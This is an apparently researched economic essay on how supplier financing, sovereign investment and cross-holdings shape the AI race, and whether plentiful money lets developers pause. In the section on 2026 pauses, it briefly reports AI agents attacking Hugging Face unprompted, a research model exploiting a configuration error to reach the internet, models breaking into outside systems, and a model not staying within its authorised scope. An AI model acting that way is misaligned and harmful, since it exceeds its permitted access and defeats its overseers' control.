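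Sci-Tech Today repeated reports that OpenAI had to go public by the end of the year or achieve AGI. The filing contradicts the deadline and does not confirm the AGI condition. Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached", but his statement does not settle whether reaching AGI could trigger a payment.

Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by August, although OpenAI had not gone public, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). Either OpenAI met an undisclosed milestone or Amazon used its right to pay early. Paying early would not prove that Amazon wanted customers more than returns, because it was buying at February's price while OpenAI's valuation was rising.

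A dollar that Amazon invests in OpenAI can return as follows:

1. Amazon pays $1 for OpenAI shares.
2. OpenAI spends the dollar on Amazon's cloud.
3. Amazon's cloud business kept about 35 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit in 2025. At that margin, the rest pays for electricity, buildings, chips and staff.
4. Amazon still owns the shares, which have in effect cost it 65 cents.

OpenAI also promised about $2 of extra cloud spending for every dollar Amazon invested. If it pays in full, Amazon's profit on those sales would cover about 70 cents of each dollar invested. Nvidia keeps a larger share of its sales, with a gross margin (what remains after the cost of making the product) of over 70 per cent. But a cloud company often buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI, so Nvidia's money often returns to it indirectly. Nvidia's $30 billion is also a small part of the cost of 5 gigawatts,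 which would be $250 billion to $300 billion by its chief executive's estimate, so most of the money has to come from others.

This calculation overstates the suppliers' gain if they could have sold the same capacity to someone else. If Amazon had another buyer for its servers, its 35 cents are not extra profit. Suppliers therefore have little reason to finance a customer while chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, but a strong reason to do so for capacity they fear they may not fill in 2028 or later.

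Anthropic has a similar arrangement with Amazon. In April 2026 Amazon promised $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more tied to commercial milestones, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested, according to InterCapital. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, or at least $4.40 for each newly promised dollar.

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, found evidence that cloud companies thought about their investments in this way. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and calls the arrangement "circular spending". One cloud company listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another noted that it could resell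 the capacity or use it itself if its partner defaulted, so it saw little to lose.

For Amazon, at least, the return on its Anthropic investment turned out to matter more than cloud sales. Amazon's and Google's early notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic listed at $83. At that price, Amazon's stake was worth about $158 billion. Amazon's profit on $110 billion of cloud sales over ten years would be about $39 billion at the 2025 margin. Amazon could not have known this when it first invested in 2023, but such high returns make any other motive hard to detect.

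A bust would better test whether suppliers keep funding their customers, and the telecoms bust of 2001 suggests they may not. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to young network companies so that they could buy its products. It financed them for longer than a cautious bank might have, but when its own finances deteriorated, it refused another loan to one of them, Winstar, which soon went bankrupt.

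### A chipmaker that pays its customers in shares

In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, gave OpenAI a warrant, or right, to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to AMD's filing. OpenAI earns the right in stages as it takes delivery of up to 6 gigawatts of chips, and AMD's share price must also reach rising targets, the last of them $600. If OpenAI earned the whole warrant, it would be worth at least $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. AMD agreed to a similar warrant with Meta in February 2026.

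The warrant works as a discount that AMD's other shareholders pay for through dilution. It rewards OpenAI for taking chips quickly, but the discount shrinks or disappears if AMD's share price falls. OpenAI would lose this help in a crash, when other money would also be hard to find. Supplier finance of this kind therefore amplifies the effect of stock market swings on AI developers' funding.

### Capacity that must be used

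Supplier deals push developers towards speed mainly through compute commitments. A developer that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them saves almost nothing by skipping a large training run, so it has little financial reason to leave the chips idle.

UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, citing Fortune, put Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, between the earlier estimates by Reuters and *The New York Times*. Suppliers might finance some of the infrastructure, with up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

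Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows how much revenue a developer needs to justify such spending. Anthropic will owe SpaceX about $37 billion a year once all the capacity is running. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $2.07 of revenue for each dollar of compute. To keep that ratio, the SpaceX capacity would have to support about $77 billion of revenue a year. That is close to Anthropic's entire run rate in November, when some of the capacity was already in use. Anthropic can also cancel the contract, which makes it less binding than most of Anthropic's other contracts.

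Developers can keep their chips busy without cutting tests, by selling more of an existing model or running safety experiments on spare capacity. They face pressure to release early when customers would not buy enough of the old model to cover the payments for the chips. Investment milestones add to that pressure. Anthropic, for example, gets more of Amazon's money if it meets commercial targets, which neither company has published.

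### Governments as investors

Sovereign funds invest a state's money. They can wait decades for a return, and no clients can demand their money back. Some also want data centres, chips or a place in the industry for their country.

| Fund | Developers it backed | Related deals |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, xAI | none announced with either developer as part of the funding |
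| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | none announced |
| Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | xAI, $3 billion | plan for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia for xAI |

GIC looks most like an ordinary, patient investor. It helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and apparently received only shares. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) obtained more. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, built by the Emirati company G42. *OpenAI cuts its valuation target to $1.25tn* (Dina 2026) reports that in October 2026 investors from the UAE were leading OpenAI's new round with the American fund Coatue while OpenAI negotiated for more computing capacity in the UAE. The report of the negotiation relies on one unnamed person. If it is right, OpenAI was seeking money and computing capacity from the same country at once,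 and the UAE could use each as leverage in negotiating the other.

Anthropic was more reluctant to take Gulf money. CNBC reported in 2024 that the company had ruled out Saudi buyers, on national-security grounds, for its shares being sold by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, though an Emirati fund bought some of them. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

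He thought the Gulf could supply $100 billion or more, and that without such money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He still opposed building large training clusters there, because authoritarian governments could use control of them to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He wanted investors who would get shares and nothing else, but he also worried that the hope of future investment would give them soft power over the company.

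The memo is better evidence of motive than a prospectus, because Amodei was admitting something embarrassing to employees. But he also wanted to win them over, which gave him a reason to make the money sound indispensable. On its face, the memo supports a mixture of claims (a) and (b). It suggests that Amodei already wanted to be at the frontier, and that the money available to rivals led him to accept investors he had reason to avoid. Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's round that September, and MGX joined the next one.

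### Rivals that supply and own each other

SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, sells computing capacity to its competitor Anthropic. The first agreement, in May 2026, was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Within five months the companies had raised it to as much as $120.5 billion. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the company training Grok 5 at its second Memphis data centre while renting capacity at both Memphis sites to Anthropic.

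SpaceX has a strong reason to keep its rival Anthropic as a customer. Parsewise's *A Story in Numbers* puts SpaceX's 2025 revenue at $18.7 billion, and Anthropic's payments at the full rate would be about twice that. A slowdown at Anthropic would now hurt SpaceX even if it helped Grok. SpaceX also gained some power over Anthropic, because the original terms let either company leave with 90 days' notice.

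Google has an even closer tie to Anthropic. It owns 13.7 per cent of the company, supplies it with chips and cloud services, and competes with it through Gemini. Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on suppliers that are also rivals. UA.News reported that under a plan Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, other companies will provide buildings and power while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself.

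The main cross-holdings in 2026 were as follows.

| Company | Stakes in other developers | Own AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic (13.7%); SpaceX, since 2015 | Gemini |
| Amazon | Anthropic (14.7%); OpenAI (about 6% by August, at March's valuation) | Nova |
| Microsoft | OpenAI (about 27% in October 2025); Anthropic | MAI |
| Nvidia | OpenAI (about 3.5% at March's valuation); Anthropic, SSI, Thinking Machines and others | Nemotron |

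OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 round not to back certain rivals, including Anthropic and xAI, according to press reports. But by November 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon all owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing, with Nvidia taking $10 billion, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*.

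### What the competition authorities found

Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), so a large stake does not bring matching voting power. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon could have owned 23.8 per cent if it had converted all its notes, but Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* notes that non-voting shares have historically kept such deals out of formal merger review.

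FTC staff looked beyond voting rights to the partnerships' contracts. They found that cloud companies had varying degrees of consultation rights, exclusivity rights and access to confidential information. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud. One cloud company received weekly figures on its partner's revenue, and at least one planned to use its partner's model outputs to train its own models. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019 and had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024.

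In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pausing harder. A cloud company that invests in a rival developer and can observe its work has less reason to fear such progress. But the information flows mostly one way, so the developer gets no such reassurance about its investor.

The staff blacked out many details, usually did not say which partnership a finding concerned, and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. They had company documents only up to September 2024. Ferguson (2025) partly disagreed with the staff in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, and he became the FTC's chairman three days later. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain because the agency's priorities were changing.

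OpenAI has since gained more freedom to choose its computing suppliers by committing to spend more with Microsoft. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's computing contracts before anyone else, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, GeekWire reported.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the narrower question of whether each partnership amounted to a merger it could investigate. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not, because Anthropic's British business was too small, and that Google's did not, because Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's policy since 2019 but did not control it, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA did not decide in any of these cases that the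 partnership was good for competition.

### Whether shared owners calm competition

An investor who owns shares in two rivals loses on one when the other takes its customers. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested whether this weakens competition between American airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same fund managers.

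Azar and colleagues started from a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A route split equally between two airlines scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Their version also counts shared owners, so if the same investors own both airlines in equal proportions, the score rises to 10,000, as if the two were one company. They compared changes in this score with changes in fares on each route between 2001 and 2014. Fares were about 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

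Rising fares could also attract investors, so the researchers studied the fund manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors. The deal combined the two firms' airline shares for reasons that had little to do with any particular route, and fares rose more on the routes where the deal increased common ownership most.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reached the opposite conclusion about the same industry in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The combined score includes market shares as well as ownership, and they found that market shares produced the link with fares. The results also depended on how researchers treated shareholders' control while airlines were bankrupt. Azar and colleagues defended their findings. Critics also doubt that fund managers ever tell an airline to charge more, but shared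 owners could raise fares without instructions by putting less pressure on managers to compete.

Even if the airline result is right, it may not apply to AI. A fund that owns airlines earns nothing extra when they buy more aircraft, but Nvidia earns money whenever developers buy more chips. If racing led OpenAI to spend an extra $10 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would make about $7 billion of gross profit and, through its 3.5 per cent stake in OpenAI, bear only $350 million of the cost. A supplier that owns shares in every contender can therefore gain from a race that lowers the value of all those shares.

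Google is a better candidate for restraint, because it competes with the company it partly owns. Gan does not consider cross-holdings, but his equations can include one. Suppose Google is one of his three labs and owns 13.7 per cent of another, Anthropic. The stake reduces Google's loss if Anthropic wins and increases its loss in a catastrophe. Google would then accept a month's delay if it removed at least about 6.9 per cent of accumulated hazard, compared with 8.3 per cent without the stake. The change is modest, and Anthropic, which owns no part of Google in this example, would have no new reason to slow down.

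Little in developers' behaviour so far resembles the airline result. Prices for AI text processing fell steeply while cross-holdings grew, and Google kept releasing models that competed with Claude. Price is an imperfect test, because a shared owner might care more about safety or spending than about what customers pay. But the public calls to slow down in September 2026 came from the developers' chief executives, and Amazon put another $35 billion into OpenAI the same year it increased its stake in Anthropic.

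## Whether plentiful money can slow a race

A company's runway is the number of months its cash will last at the rate it is losing money. A developer with a short runway has to raise more money soon, and a new model is the best thing it can show investors. A developer with years of runway does not need a release to raise money soon, so it can wait. This is the main argument for claim (c), that plentiful money lets developers slow down. A related argument is that the owners of a failing company may gamble on a risky release, because a bad outcome would add little to their losses.

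### A release decision at a rich company and a failing one

Suppose two developers have each built a model with a serious flaw. A developer that releases its model at once has an 80 per cent chance of adding $20 billion to its value and a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves it worthless. If it spends six months fixing the flaw, it avoids the disaster but loses some customers to rivals, so the model adds only $10 billion.

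| | Value without the model | Average value if it releases now | Value if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company | $100 billion | $96 billion | $110 billion |
| Failing company | $2 billion | $17.6 billion | $12 billion |

The rich company should wait and the failing one should gamble. If the failing company has only three months of cash and cannot borrow more, it cannot wait.

With these numbers, a company worth more than $30 billion does better by waiting. If investors put $30 billion into the failing company, it would be worth $32 billion, and waiting would be slightly better ($42 billion against $41.6 billion). This assumes that a disaster would also use up the new cash, for example through lawsuits. If the cash were safe whatever happened, it would let the company operate for longer but give its owners no extra reason for caution.

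### Two promises to resist commercial pressure

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's company, is the clearest attempt to use investors' money to avoid being rushed. When it launched in June 2024, its founders wrote that its business model left safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". But in the same announcement they promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so they were offering freedom from customers' deadlines, not a slow pace. Sutskever said in his November 2025 interview that the company might drop its plan to sell nothing before superintelligence and release something earlier. SSI had published no model by late August 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether its money made it more careful.

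Dario Amodei made a similar claim for Anthropic on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. He wrote that Anthropic would take as long as it needed with training and releases to be confident they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He added that its stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Hindustan Times.

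The money from the listing cannot explain Anthropic's main act of restraint that autumn, which was to delay training its next model. Anthropic had disclosed the delay by 26 October, more than three weeks before it sold the shares. But it already had more than $130 billion at the end of June, so earlier funding may have helped.

Anthropic also sounded less resolute when it was trying to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks the company used its prospectus to play down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic promised investors less sacrifice before they bought shares than it promised the public afterwards, which would suggest it expected shareholders to dislike the sacrifice.

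### Why a rich developer may still hurry

Anthropic has committed to spend far more money than it has. In its revised prospectus, it reported about $895.4 billion in committed spending at the end of September 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: 9 things investors must examine before betting on Claude maker*. That is more than the press had estimated, and nearly four times the cash Anthropic would hold after its listing, judging by its June balance and the expected proceeds. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* put the commitments made since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, leaving out contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. Even this lower total equals almost 13 years of Anthropic's sales at the pace of the first half of 2026.

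Contracts like these can make a rich company more willing to take risks. Suppose the $100 billion company in the example owes its suppliers $75 billion for chips it turns out not to need. Its owners then have only $25 billion to lose. Releasing the flawed model is worth $36 billion on average and waiting is worth $35 billion, so the company does slightly better by releasing.

Shareholders may also lose patience. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that investors would press the company to spend what it raised, perhaps by buying other businesses. Shareholders cannot outvote the founders, who hold a majority of votes, but the share price could still fall.

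Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning that its training delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but there was no sign that they reacted badly to it.

Anthropic's employees may care more about the share price than outside investors do. Shares and options they had yet to receive made up roughly $400 billion of the $1.5 trillion valuation at listing, so a 10 per cent fall would cost them about $40 billion. Employees also have some power over the company's safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that they and the founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. However, a disaster would ruin their shares too, which gives them a reason to be careful.

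The last difficulty is that a funding boom also enriches rivals. In the example, a company that waits six months loses half the model's value to competitors. If those competitors had enough chips and salespeople to take all of it, a company that waited would gain nothing from the model, and every company worth less than $80 billion would do better by releasing immediately. Money that reaches every developer gives each more to lose from a disaster, but it can also increase how much each loses by waiting.

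### What developers held back in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Several of that year's pauses followed this attack or similar incidents at Anthropic. The table lists the main cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with each company's financial position at the time.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave | Its money at the time |
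|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | general release of Claude Mythos | too dangerous for public release | raised $30 billion in February and more in May |
| August | OpenAI | two weeks of training on models meant for release; its largest planned run for longer | the Hugging Face attack; a new model's possible hacking ability | heavy losses, five months after a $122 billion round |
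| Summer | Anthropic | some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises, for several weeks | its models had broken into outside systems during tests | over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June |
| By mid-September | Meta | launch of a Muse model | safety and security concerns | large advertising profits |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | training of its most capable models | a research model had reached the internet | heavy losses; seeking up to $30 billion |
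| Late September | OpenAI | the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | the same |
| November to January | Anthropic | pre-training of its next frontier model | a higher safety and security standard | the same cash, plus about $105 billion from its listing and private sale |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported the company's statement that tighter security had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had also paused a quarter of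 its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

The September pause was shorter but broader. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. They said they had not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

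Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably set OpenAI back by only weeks, because Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Anthropic seems to have lost more by holding back Claude Mythos. Amodei wrote on X in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. But Anthropic's partners were using a preview version before the general release. The company was also short of chips, and a developer that cannot serve all its existing customers loses less by delaying a model.

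Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is the hardest case to assess. In its October prospectus, Anthropic attributed a delay of more than a month to the need to protect its technology from theft, according to The Indian Express (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the run would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also delayed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

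Some of this protects Anthropic's business as well as the public, since the stolen model would be its most valuable property. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed.

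Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, but outsiders cannot measure it.

### Whether money or safety incidents explain the pattern

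Three of the seven cases followed incidents in which models accessed systems they were not supposed to reach. In two others, the company had found something worrying about a particular model. These events explain the timing much better than money does. Anthropic's cash grew greatly between February and June, but the company suspended its riskier training exercises only after its models had broken into outside systems. SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June, released new Grok models in July and August, and is not known to have paused training.

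OpenAI is the main evidence against the simple version of claim (c), that a company needs plenty of money before it can afford to stop. It lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter of 2026, or about $118 million a day. At that rate, it lost about $1.3 billion during the 11-day pause in September. It would have lost most of that anyway, but delaying its next model also delayed revenue that might reduce the losses. When it paused, it was seeking up to $30 billion from investors, and it had raised only half of that by mid-November. Anthropic lost about $6 million a day in the same quarter, so by the runway argument it should find stopping much easier.

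The numerical example can explain why OpenAI stopped anyway. If the incidents raised the estimated chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent, releasing the flawed model would be worth $8.8 billion to the failing company, while waiting would still be worth $12 billion. Once the chance of disaster passes 50 per cent, even a company with nothing to lose does better by waiting, provided that its cash lasts, so a frightening enough incident can stop a poor developer as well as a rich one.

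OpenAI's owners also had a great deal to lose, unlike those of the failing company in the gambling argument. Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March, even though it was short of cash relative to its losses and contracts. Its pauses therefore count against the idea that a developer needs a long runway to stop, but they do not test whether a nearly worthless developer would gamble. No leading developer was in that position in 2026.

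Money may still have affected how long developers waited and whether they needed an incident to prompt them. Anthropic, the developer that has raised the most cash from investors, made the only delay in the table that a company says was not prompted by an incident or a worrying model. That delay lasted six weeks or more, about four times as long as OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. Anthropic's hold on Mythos lasted about four months. This is what we would expect if claim (c) were true, but the comparison is loose, because OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether, while Anthropic postponed one run and carried on with smaller ones.

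Pauses can also affect funding. OpenAI's incidents and delays may have been among the reasons investors offered it less than it wanted that autumn. If so, its shortage of money partly resulted from the trouble that made it pause.

### What the pacing proposals say about commercial pressure

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blamed commercial incentives for spurring a "race to the bottom" that could make AI's dangers worse. He proposed a "race to the top" instead, in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. But he said he was persuaded to call for a slowdown that September by the Hugging Face attack and the speed of recent progress, which was partly due to AI helping to build AI. He did not say that Anthropic's wealth had made slowing down affordable.

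The plan had three steps. Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their findings, whatever other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would need an exemption from American competition law. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the only step Anthropic had committed to taking alone was to be watched, and that slowing down always depended on others.

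In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic took the same position in its prospectus. The Indian Express reported that the company told investors that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue. It also warned that its safeguards might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals, according to TechCentral.ie. Having $130 billion did not remove this worry, because the worry is about losing customers, not running out of cash.

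The delayed training run does not contradict that position, because postponing one run is different from keeping to a slower pace afterwards. Tech Trenches reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old speed, a developer that stopped work for six weeks of a year would still make as much progress that year as it previously made in 92 weeks.

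*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed an open letter on pacing by late September. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require, which implies that they did not expect companies, however rich, to manage it alone.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its reported terms cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so a company that slows down still bears the disadvantage alone. It could help indirectly if auditors revealed that a rival was cutting corners, but the reported terms would not force that rival to slow down.

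OpenAI described the disadvantages of restraint more explicitly in a post on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it wrote that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reported that OpenAI wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. A company asking for rules that bind its competitors has reason to exaggerate such disadvantages. Still, OpenAI complained about rivals, not investors, although it needed investors' money more than any other developer.

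Amodei's second essay went further than his first by asking for a law. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using new models that significantly advance the frontier to help build better ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, with an exception for safety and security work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He says the company sometimes does this, but not always. Amodei also promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would recognise this.

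Anthropic's lobbying was less ambitious than the essay. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules, though an Anthropic policy official soon said the company would revise that part. By the time of the second essay, Amodei opposed broad limits on what states could do.

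Tech Trenches also argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, while a lab trying to reach the frontier would pay the same with a fraction of the money. A start-up with one year of cash could use up between a sixth and a quarter of it during a single wait of 60 to 90 days if it had no other useful work to do. A rule that slowed every frontier developer would then favour the richest, which may be one reason they are willing to propose it.

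## How to separate the effect of money from its causes

Funding and the pace of AI releases both rose after 2023, but that does not show that money made developers race, because other processes would produce the same pattern. To rule them out, a researcher needs a change in funding whose cause had nothing to do with AI.

### Why money and racing rise together

Good news about AI can increase both investment and racing. ChatGPT's release, for example, led to both Google's "code red" and Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI, so money and racing rose together even if neither caused the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) observes that AI labs finance their budgets largely from investors' expectations, not current revenue. If so, a developer's budget partly reflects how hopeful people are about AI, and the same hope can make its rivals hurry. This was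 less true of Anthropic by 2026, when its sales covered its computing costs.

Racing can also increase a developer's funding. A developer that decides to match a rival's next model may sign contracts for chips first and raise the money afterwards.

Developers also affect each other, which makes simple comparisons between them misleading. Suppose extra money leads one company to cut its testing from 20 days to 16, and a rival that received nothing cuts its own from 20 to 17 to keep up. Comparing the two would show a difference of one day, although the money shortened testing by four days at one company and three at the other.

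Finally, fewer than ten companies train models at or near the frontier, so one company's unusual year can create a pattern or hide one.

### A regression that reports the wrong number

A simple regression draws the best straight line through a set of points. Here its slope would show how much racing rises, on average, with each extra unit of money. Suppose that the truth is:

racing = 0.2 × money + 0.6 × optimism

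money = optimism + noise

Noise stands for everything else that affects fundraising, such as a founder's contacts. Optimism and noise are unrelated, and each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1.

The regression slope is the covariance of racing and money (how much they move together) divided by the variance of money. The variance of money is 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance is 0.2 × 2 from the effect of money plus 0.6 × 1 from optimism, for a total of 1. The slope is therefore 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, two and a half times the true effect of 0.2. The extra 0.3 is half of optimism's effect, because half of the variance in money comes from optimism.

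Money can appear to affect racing even when it doesn't. In the last row of the table, optimism has no effect, and developers raise half a unit of money for each unit of racing, plus noise that varies as much as racing does.

| What is really happening | True effect of money | Effect the regression reports |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism raises both, and money has a small effect | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Optimism raises both, and money has no effect | 0 | 0.3 |
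| Racing leads developers to raise money, and money has no effect | 0 | 0.4 |

Data on a thousand developers would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but no more accurate. Including a measure of optimism in the regression would help, but only to the extent that the measure is accurate. If share valuations tracked optimism but were half noise, including them would lower the first row's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.4.

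### What a useful change in funding looks like

Suppose a lottery gave some developers one extra unit of money. The winners would be no more optimistic than the losers on average, so they would race harder than the losers by 0.2, the true effect of the money. Researchers look for events that work like this lottery, as Kortum and Lerner did with the 1979 change in pension rules.

To isolate the effect of money, a researcher needs an event that noticeably changes how much money frontier developers have, changes it more for some than for others, and doesn't affect racing in any other way. Suppose each unit of money adds 0.2 to a developer's racing. If an event cut a developer's money by one unit but also alarmed it enough to add 0.3 to its racing, racing would rise by 0.1. A researcher who overlooked the alarm would conclude that losing money makes developers race harder.

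### Interest rates and Silicon Valley Bank, 2022–2023

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022 and 2023 to fight inflation, a reason unrelated to AI. When safe investments pay more, investors usually put less into young companies. American start-ups raised $170.6 billion in 2023, down from $242.2 billion the year before, according to Reuters' *US startup funding drops 30% in 2023 despite AI frenzy* (2024). Worldwide, start-up funding fell 38 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

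Higher interest rates seem to have squeezed ordinary AI companies about as much as other start-ups, but not the leading developers, whose racing is in dispute. Tech Brew (2024) reported that funding for AI start-ups rose from $45.8 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2023, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection took about $18 billion of the 2023 total. That leaves about $32 billion for all the others, perhaps 30 per cent less than they raised in 2022.

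Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to many start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its failure is a poor test of how losing capital affects AI developers, because AI companies raised 58 per cent more in Series A rounds (usually a company's first large venture round) that quarter than in the previous one, while other companies raised 54 per cent less, according to Carta's *It's been a tough year to raise VC—unless you're an AI startup*. The effect of the failure is also hard to separate from that of rising interest rates. Quarterly venture investment had already fallen by more than 60 per cent before the bank failed, according to PitchBook's *The Collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), and a business school president quoted in Scientific American's *What the Silicon Valley Bank Collapse Means for Science Start-ups* called the collapse "an effect rather than a cause".

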